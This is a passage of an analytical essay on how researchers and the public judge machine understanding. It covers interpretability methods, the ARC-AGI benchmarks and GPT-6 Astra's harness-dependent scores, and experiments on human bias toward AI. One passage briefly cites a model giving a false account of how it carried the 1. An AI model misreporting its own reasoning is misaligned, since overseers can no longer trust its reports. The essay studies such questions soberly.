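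The second study, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), raises a more serious problem. It examines the method researchers use to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers train a map that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables and back. They then change a variable, translate the change back into the network, and see whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. The score is the percentage of cases in which it does.

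For example, a model completing the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should name Juana. A simple algorithm would record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then name the other person. If the model uses this algorithm and a researcher changes the record from "second" to "first", the model should answer "Kristi" instead.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for a task the network performs, if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. The most important assumption is that the network's internal activity preserves all the information in its input. The map can then use that information to carry out the algorithm itself and select an internal state that makes the network give the required answer, so a perfect map doesn't show that the network carries out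 the algorithm.

They also showed that this happens in practice. With a sufficiently complex map, they got scores of 100% on the task about giving for language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They also got high scores for two small trained models that had never learned the task. A perfect score is just as likely whether or not the model uses the algorithm, so by the earlier probability calculation, it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

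Philosophers had raised a similar worry about computation in general. Searle suggested that the molecules in the wall behind him must be moving in some pattern that matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. If any pattern can count as running a program, we learn nothing about a system by saying that it runs one.

### Restrictions that restore a test

The obvious remedy is to limit how complicated the map can be before seeing the results. Many researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate or rescale the internal activity but can't carry out a long calculation of their own. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps scored low early in training and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope if the maps were detecting something the model had learned.

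Linear maps rely on networks storing information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable stored non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. If a large model did, a linear map could miss the variable, and a critic could wrongly conclude that it was absent. Li and colleagues' first attempt with Othello-GPT could have led to the same wrong conclusion. Their linear probes failed because they were trained to detect "black" and "white".

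Linear maps can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases in which a linear map links unrelated features that together imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps made such errors more likely, but the strictest maps, which allow only rotation, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, so no single setting is reliable for every task.

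Other checks work for any form of map. One is to repeat the analysis on a network that certainly doesn't use the algorithm, such as one with random parameters, as Li and colleagues did with their probes. If the method finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained model is very weak evidence that the model uses it. Another check is to test the map on cases unlike those used to create it. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the task about giving on one set of names and tested them on another, and the complicated maps failed. Those maps had apparently been fitted to manipulate the model for particular names, and didn't identify anything in the model that recorded who was giving.

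Researchers should also test rival explanations with the same method and look for an intervention for which they predict different results. If the bag of heuristics and the rotation method predict different errors after researchers disable the same units, an experiment could favour one of them. If nobody can describe such a difference, the two explanations are probably not separate claims about mechanism.

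These restrictions apply to both sides. An enthusiast who claims that a model contains a reasoning algorithm should say how often the same method finds that algorithm in untrained networks. A critic who says a model contains only surface statistics should say what internal structure would refute this, and should not respond to every positive result by calling the map too powerful.

### Do internal findings speak for themselves?

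Even if researchers find a structure that passes all of these checks, they still have to decide whether to call it understanding. Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds, each tied to something researchers can look for in a model.

| Kind of understanding | What the model has to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites the different ways one thing can appear | The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
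| State-of-the-world | Links between features that match the facts, kept up to date where the facts change | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact circuit that produces many facts from one rule | Modular addition by rotation |

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in a model, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, that appeared when the model read about the bridge in various languages or saw pictures of it. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model says and isn't merely correlated with it.

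Beckmann and Queloz think that mechanisms of these kinds exist alongside memorised phrases and crude shortcuts, sometimes for the same task, so one has to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. They do not claim that language models understand everything they talk about. Their question is better than whether "AI understands". A critic could accept it and still find that a given answer came from a shortcut.

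But their definition of understanding is a conceptual thesis, and the examples don't prove it. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock has the compact general rule that the definition requires. It can't add on a 114-hour clock, tell the time or say what a number is. Some people would say the network understands modular addition, and others would say it only performs it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers cannot say what an internal state is without observing how a system behaves in many situations. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. In court, the two states could have much the same effects. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the situation, for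 instance by asking whether she would trust the client with her own savings.

A probe used to find what a model "takes to be true" may not show which state it has found, or even whether that state has to do with truth. If a probe is trained on a list of true and false sentences, most of the true ones will also be widely believed by experts, and the probe could be detecting expert belief instead. Friedman and Duede point to Othello-GPT as another case in which the results depended on the researchers' choice of labels.

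Part of this argument comes from neuroscience. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues warned that nobody could work out that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. One has to know about flight before asking what feathers contribute to it. Similarly, researchers properly understood a circuit in electric fish only after watching the fish hunt. The fish respond to narrow electrical signals from prey and broad ones from other fish. Experimenters who used only broad signals had missed the mechanism that filters the narrow ones.

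This criticism is fair, but it applies less to the best studies of mechanism than to studies that rely on probes alone. Li and colleagues called the internal pattern in Othello-GPT a board because editing it changed which moves the model predicted. Yang and colleagues identified variables by how the models completed patterns. Both groups used behaviour to interpret what they found inside the models, though only in a narrow range of situations. Friedman and Duede accept that internal mechanisms are worth studying, and object mainly to treating such study as sufficient.

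Behaviour isn't always sufficient either. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to make choices for fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. A hidden formula set how much each character cared about features like noise and price. The researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered. Early in training, the model chose well but described its preferences badly. Later it did both well, although nobody had trained it to describe them.

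They used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing were more like the parts that mattered for describing, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. Someone who saw only the models' choices could not have told the two groups apart.

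Atkinson and colleagues needed behaviour to find out what the internal measure meant, because they had to compare the models' descriptions with their choices to learn which models were accurate. They could then propose using the measure where descriptions are hard to check. No one yet knows whether it works outside this artificial task, and a false description like Claude's account of carrying the 1 would be a good test.

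## A benchmark followed from launch to near-perfect scores: ARC-AGI

Outsiders can rarely study the internals of the leading commercial models. The AI researcher François Chollet approached the question of mechanism differently, by designing a test that a system should pass only if it gets its answers in the right way. He and his colleagues have published three versions of the test, called ARC-AGI, and commented on the scores before and after each breakthrough. Their record is easier to judge than most because the same people set the standard and reacted when machines met it.

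### Skill and how a system acquires it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two people who started with the same knowledge play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand. By Chollet's definition, the person who needed fifty games is more intelligent.

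*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes the full definition, which measures this efficiency over a range of tasks and takes into account a system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, would have perfect skill but almost no intelligence, since its programmers supplied all the answers. Chollet's condition is about how a system acquired an ability, and it doesn't require the system's internal steps to resemble a person's.

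Nobody can work out this efficiency for a commercial model, because developers don't publish their training data and there is no agreed unit for knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* objects that its author had never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Chollet's practical solution was to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone. His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object and some basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice should not help much. If the design works, the score is evidence of how a system got its answers, unless developers find a way to practise.

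### A typical puzzle

The puzzles use before-and-after grids like those in ConceptARC, and the solver has to find the rule. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the rule might be to complete a pattern, move objects as if gravity were pulling them, or remove everything except the largest structure. Here is an invented puzzle of the last type, where R, B and G stand for red, blue and green.

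```
Input 1      Output 1     Input 2      Output 2     Test input
R R . . .    R R . . .    . R . . .    . . . . .    . . G G G
R R . . B    R R . . .    . . . B B    . . . B B    B . . G .
. . . . B    . . . . .    G G . B .    . . . B .    B . . . .
G . . . .    . . . . .    . . . B B    . . . B B    . . R R .
```

The first pair fits the rule "keep the red shape", but the second pair rules it out. The right answer to the test is a grid with only the green shape. However, "keep the most common colour" also fits both pairs and gives the same answer. That rule would fail on a grid with one large blue shape and many scattered red squares. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves one of these puzzles has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related ones.

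### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition in 2020, with a score of about 20%. The language models GPT-3 and GPT-4o scored 0% and, in 2024, only 5%, respectively. Chollet argued that such models did poorly because they "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, they retrieve and run small stored programs but can't combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar problem.

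In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. He said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen but still failed some very easy tasks, and that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By his account, he and his colleagues had said dozens of times that year that the benchmark was not a decisive test for AGI.

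Chollet also expected o3 to score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. This forecast could easily have been wrong, but the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored well under 10%. His general criterion was that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

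His account of how o3 worked is less convincing. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, and so differed in kind from earlier language models, though he admitted that he was speculating. This let him give o3 credit while still maintaining that ordinary language models cannot adapt to new problems. If o3 was simply a language model with further training in reasoning, his claim about language models was too broad. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), makes the narrower, testable claim that models that do no extra reasoning while answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

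Practice may also have raised o3's score. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. This became more important in September 2026, when Cognizant reported that a tiny model trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles had solved about 76% of the public evaluation set. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single graphics chip. o3 had scored 82.8% on the same set at the lower of its two computing-power settings.

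A model that has seen only coloured grids has little or no general intelligence, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require it. This gives critics independent evidence that the test is weaker than it looked, though it doesn't show that o3 used the same method. Low scores are also weaker evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, since GPT-4o's 5% may partly reflect a lack of practice with grids.

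### ARC-AGI-2 and the suspicion of practice

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but rules that took more steps to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30 for the original. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%.

By March 2026 ARC Prize suspected that developers had trained leading models for both versions, deliberately or not. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model would encounter very little that was new in the private test, even if none of the test's items had leaked.

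ARC Prize had some evidence for this. Its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much training on that material raised its score. One way to find out would be to give models new puzzles in an unfamiliar format, with rules no harder than before.

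The technical paper is not entirely consistent about these scores. It says progress on ARC-AGI-2 confirms that modern models excel at reasoning, but a few paragraphs later it says training on similar puzzles may have greatly reduced or removed the need to adapt during the test. Both could be partly true, but ARC Prize cannot count the whole improvement as evidence of reasoning and also attribute it to practice.

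### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The third version, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said that success would require "exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition, and alignment".

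ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, it divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. The formula would give 1% to a model that takes 100, but ARC Prize stops a model after five times the median number of human actions. On this level, it would stop the model at 50 actions and give it a score of zero.

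Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

These rules explain the low scores at launch. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that completed the first level of every five-level game, but took three times as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%. A score below 1% therefore does not mean a model completed fewer than 1% of the levels.

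ARC Prize announced the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%", which is also easy to misread. It meant that at least two of about ten people had completed each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. In total, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 complains that the designers "cook their metrics" by taking the human baseline only from people who succeeded and then penalising any machine that does worse. The accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize published its method, but an average member of the public would not score 100%.

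In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the scoring baseline for each level from the second-best person to the median person who completed it. ARC Prize explained that luck had affected the old baseline, because an early choice in one game could rule out the shortest solution. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level could make up for a slightly inefficient one, although a game's total still cannot exceed 100%. The changes were principled and made the test slightly easier, raising scores for both people and machines by about half a percentage point. No model was then close to passing.

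### Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter" harness. A harness is the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and inputs during a test. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The provider adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

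Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the runs with the adapter, because a model that efficient could not have scored as low as 62.7%. The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because solving a game in fewer moves takes fewer calls to the model.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. She also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the standard harness. In July, OpenAI ran Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories, which allows a fairer comparison. Sol scored 38.3% in that run, according to The Decoder's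 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and condensed histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In this table, a better harness adds 31 to 37 points, while a better model adds 55 to 62. The two setups in the right-hand column may not be identical, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, Constantin's headline is wrong.

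Whether the adapter was fair depends on what the test is for. The people who took the test remembered their earlier moves and their reasoning at the time. Under the standard harness, a model lacks much of that memory, rather like a person with amnesia who has to rely on notes. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing Astra with people, and the standard score for comparing it with other companies' models.

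Critics can reply that ARC Prize listed memory among the abilities it was testing, so a harness that manages memory does part of the task for the model. This is a reasonable objection to crediting the model alone, but a weaker one to crediting the whole system OpenAI sells, since people want to know what that system can do.

ARC Prize changed its position on harnesses. The March paper said official scores would not use one, because a person who knows the games can build a strategy into the software. It cited a harness designed at Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In July, after OpenAI complained about Sol's low score, Chollet said harnesses made for the benchmark were still forbidden, but general settings available to all of a provider's customers were acceptable.

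That change favoured the machines, and ARC Prize made it after a disappointing result, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a critic's change. It is fairly well justified, because Chollet stated the rule before Astra's result, the rule still excludes harnesses like Duke's, and the comparison with human memory supports it independently. The rule also implies that a general memory setting should help with games its designers haven't seen. Astra's near-perfect score on private games fits that prediction much better than the Duke harness's mixed results do.

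Critics have also complained of selective reporting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed this and other revised figures to "benchmaxxing", meaning running a test repeatedly with small changes to get the highest score. The ARC-AGI-3 revision may have a more innocent explanation. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% for a lower setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of the two. That would still be selective, but the difference is only 1.3 points.

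### What ARC Prize said about AGI

After Astra's result, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that the foundation was not claiming that Astra was AGI. He said the foundation had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". According to Live Science, the foundation's reason is that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

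The foundation gave a different impression at the launch. Semafor reported that the foundation said the test would warn when true AGI arrived. This was a journalist's paraphrase, but ARC Prize had encouraged such a reading. In 2025, ARC Prize wrote on a preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, that people could declare that AGI had arrived when a system matched the learning efficiency of humans. It presented the new test as a way to compare the learning efficiency of systems and humans, and added, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." In April 2026, ARC Prize wrote, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human."

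The warning Kamradt remembered is hard to find in the foundation's writing from that time. The launch post, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), doesn't contain it, and the technical paper doesn't contain the phrase "proof of achieving AGI". He may have been thinking of something he or a colleague said at the launch event or in an interview. The clearest earlier statement is Chollet's comment on o3 in December 2024, but that was about the first version of the benchmark.

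The paper does imply the warning. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games cover very few human skills. It also calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will require new versions of the test. ARC Prize's position in September was therefore consistent with its definition. But a reader of the launch post and the preview page could reasonably have expected a near-perfect score to mean more, and the foundation should have stated this limit as prominently as its slogans.

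A test can also be more useful for ruling out AGI than for establishing it. A system that needs far more actions than people to learn simple games learns less efficiently than they do, so it falls short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Learning those games efficiently would meet only one of many requirements. Chollet had said at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize took the same view in September when it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

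### Brockman and Marcus on Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Some headlines overstated this, announcing that OpenAI had declared the AGI era. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

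Brockman's remark does badly on the four questions. He left the decision to people in the future and did not say what they should look for, so no result in the meantime could show that he was wrong. OpenAI published a definition of AGI long before Astra, but it requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and ARC-AGI-3 contains no such work. OpenAI's results on workplace tasks are more relevant. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office work and 41.4% on a test of automating business processes. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures don't show whether it outperforms people.

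OpenAI had also blamed the harness when Sol did badly. Enthusiasts often make excuses of this kind, but this one led to a prediction. If the harness was the obstacle, Sol should do better once it could keep its reasoning, and by OpenAI's figures it did.

ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with its own shorthand for keeping track of them. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a line that began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". Marcus (2026), who had long argued for symbolic methods in AI, called this use of symbols "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and that success on the benchmark did not prove AGI.

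Marcus had stated his view long before the result, and he could point to Astra's notes as evidence. This evidence supports his view better than inferring that a system must contain symbols because it succeeded. But notes are part of a model's output, and they do not show what produced its moves. Researchers could test whether Astra uses its notes to choose moves by changing the recorded direction of the hub and seeing whether its moves then suited the false direction.

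Even then, the result would support only part of Marcus's view. He acknowledged that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI built in a system for handling symbols or Astra learned its shorthand during training. If Astra learned it, anyone who said that engineers would have to build symbols in by hand was wrong. A critic who counts the symbols as a success should also consider how they got there.

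Marcus's question about robustness is a good one because the answer could go either way. A researcher could change the rules of a game halfway through and measure how many extra moves Astra and a group of people need to adjust. His prediction that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks is too weak, for the same reason as his earlier claim that new mistakes are easy to find. He also asked how Astra would do on the more definite tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

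### When the series could end

In December 2026, Faisal reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Tufa Labs won that year's separate competition for the benchmark with 72.56%. Competitors can design their systems for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability, as was the tiny model's score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize does not appear to have released a successor to ARC-AGI-3 by the time of Faisal's report.

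If ARC Prize publishes a fourth version, people will probably accuse it of moving the goalposts. Chollet's 2024 criterion offers some defence, because a new test applies the same standard as long as designers can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. But it is hard to know when to stop making new versions. A designer who fails to think of a suitable task this year may think of one next year, so nobody can ever show that creating one is impossible.

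ARC Prize could solve this by setting a limit. For example, it could say that the criterion is met if a team of designers spends a year looking for tasks that nine out of ten untrained people can do, and current models pass every one of them. It would also have to keep its standard for "easy" fixed. People already needed ten times as long for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as for one from ARC-AGI-1. Successful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games took about eight minutes, though each game contains several levels. Most attempts at the public games failed to reach the end. If the designers have to keep choosing tasks that people find harder, the gap they are measuring is closing, even if machines score close to zero at the start of each new version.

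## Surveys and experiments on the people who judge machines

ARC Prize published its standards, so anyone can check whether they changed. Most people who judge machines never write their standards down, so psychologists have to run experiments to find out whether their judgments shift as machines improve, and in which direction.

### What people value after reading about AI

Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro of Stanford became interested in this question when AlphaGo was beating the best go players. People often seemed defensive about such news. In *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), Monin said that people responded to each advance by calling it "just mimicry and pattern matching". He and Santoro suspected that people felt threatened. According to social identity theory, people define their own group partly by contrast with others, so they might respond to a clever machine by placing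 more importance on whatever it lacks.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They classed ten as shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctive ones. In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

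The published research (2023) covers five studies with 5,111 participants. Just telling people that AI was advancing had the same effect. One study examined whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Santoro and Monin also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but this did not happen. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became famous, and ask whether regular users would still feel threatened.

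Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, also found that people led to compare humans with machines put more value on qualities such as emotional responsiveness. But Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had looked for without success. In three experiments, 920 people in China rated "agency" abilities, such as planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

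| Experiment | What the two groups read | Agency rating, first group | Agency rating, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots have a lot of agency / very little | 4.65 | 5.20 |
| 2 | The same texts | 4.85 | 5.27 |
| 3 | Robots' agency is like ours / fundamentally different | 4.63 | 4.84 |

The difference in the first experiment was 0.59 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about less capable robots would give the higher rating about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had no effect. In the third experiment, this would happen only about 56% of the time. Ratings for the ability to feel hardly changed, but they were already above 6 out of 7, so they had little room to rise.

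Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found no downgrading because they asked about abilities that people have long shared with machines, such as computation. This is plausible, but answers on their own scale are ambiguous. Someone who learns that robots can plan may move towards the middle of the scale because planning now seems more essential to robots, without thinking it any less essential to humans. Their threat explanation is also only partly supported, since participants' sense that the line between humans and machines was blurring accounted for about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment.

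The third experiment comes closest to testing a retreat to mechanism. All participants read about advances in robots. One group then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and the other read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The second group felt much less threatened, averaging 4.02 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the first. An argument about mechanism can therefore be reassuring, which gives people a motive to accept it whether or not it is correct.

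Other people's views seem to shift in favour of machines. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated thinking and feeling as less uniquely human after seeing a language model's responses than before. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes how people who attribute a humanlike mind to a socially skilled machine then judge real people, particularly employees, as less human.

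None of these experiments directly tests whether people move the goalposts, because someone can decide that humour matters more to being human and still accept that a machine is intelligent. A direct test would ask people what a machine would have to do to show understanding, tell half of them that a machine had done it and half that it had failed, and then ask everyone the same question again. If those told of a success raised their standard and those told of a failure kept theirs, the participants would be making the mistake in the bottom row of the earlier probability table.

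### The same work under two labels

Labelling experiments are a better test of whether people apply equal standards. Experimenters show everyone the same poem or picture, but tell some that a person made it and others that a machine did. Any difference in the average ratings must come from the label.

In a recent series of sixteen online experiments on creative writing, participants rated texts by ChatGPT for quality, creativity and enjoyment. In the first, 1,342 participants read a poem attributed to either ChatGPT or "a poet", and the ChatGPT label lowered all three ratings. "A poet" may have raised expectations, so later experiments replaced that label with "a participant in a prior study". After this change, only enjoyment clearly fell in one experiment with 2,755 people, but all three ratings fell in another with 2,753. The ChatGPT label does lower ratings, but fairly unreliably. Magni,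 Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, also found that an AI label lowered creativity ratings in only some of their four experiments, and that people assumed the AI had made less effort.

People do not necessarily dislike the work itself. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, students rated poems and paintings without knowing who had made them. They rated the AI's poems as more creative than the human ones, and their ratings of the AI and human paintings did not differ significantly. However, they saw only four poems and four paintings, so another selection might have given a different result. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that participants felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when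 they thought the AI was human.

It can be fair to rate something lower because a machine helped to make it. Creativity depends partly on how a work was made, since a perfect copy of a great poem isn't creative. An apology is partly evidence of how the sender feels, and it is weaker evidence if a machine helped to write it. In one pair of experiments, people who learned that a message was AI-assisted thought the sender less warm if it was an apology or a thank-you, but not if it was a boast or an accusation. This looks more like a sensible inference than a general prejudice against machines. Giving identical words a lower mark for quality is harder to defend, because the label has no bearing on how well they are written.

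The pattern extends beyond art. A meta-analysis of 146 studies compared how people respond to artificial agents and to other people in matched interactions. Participants attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents. This does not establish a bias either, because the agents may have had less of both.

### What researchers believe about understanding

Experts also disagree about whether language models can understand language. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language technology. Of these, 51% agreed that some generative model "trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources," could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". That rose to 67% for a model that also had access to data like images or sensor readings.

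The question was about what some model could do in principle, so no failure by an actual model could show that those who agreed were wrong. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "non-trivial sense" meant, so two researchers, like Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, could agree about every fact and still give opposite answers.

Another statement was that researchers can, in principle, evaluate how well a model understands language from its performance on text-only benchmarks, and only 36% agreed. At least 15% of respondents must therefore have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only benchmark could measure how well it understood. That position is reasonable if they would accept other evidence, such as studies of a model's internals, but the survey had no question about that.

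Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what others in the field believed. Respondents expected 47% of the field to think that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language technology, but only 17% did. Critics of this view may have fewer opponents than they think.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question about understanding. The closest ones cover AGI and subjective experience. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers, and the median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Somebody could hold either view and still think that current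 models understand language, so these surveys cannot show whether opinion about understanding has changed since 2022.

### The ELIZA effect

People also credit machines with more understanding or feeling than they have, a tendency called the ELIZA effect. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges, she asked him to leave the room.

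People attribute minds to much simpler things than chatbots. In a 1940s experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a windblown bush for a predator but could die by failing to notice a real one. Language may strengthen the tendency, because until recently almost everything that talked sensibly was a person.

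The number of people who make this mistake with current systems depends on the question asked. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, and on average they judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. In Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's study of 300 Americans, however, two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some possibility of conscious experience. These results may be compatible, since many people could give a rating just above the minimum. They suggest most people are not convinced that chatbots have feelings, though many won't rule it out.

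The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might just strengthen the ELIZA effect. That is possible, but better performance is also what we would expect if the models really had become more capable. Someone who blames the ELIZA effect therefore needs independent evidence that the mechanism is too crude to justify the impression, like the evidence anyone can get about ELIZA by reading its program.

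### Washoe, Koko and Nim

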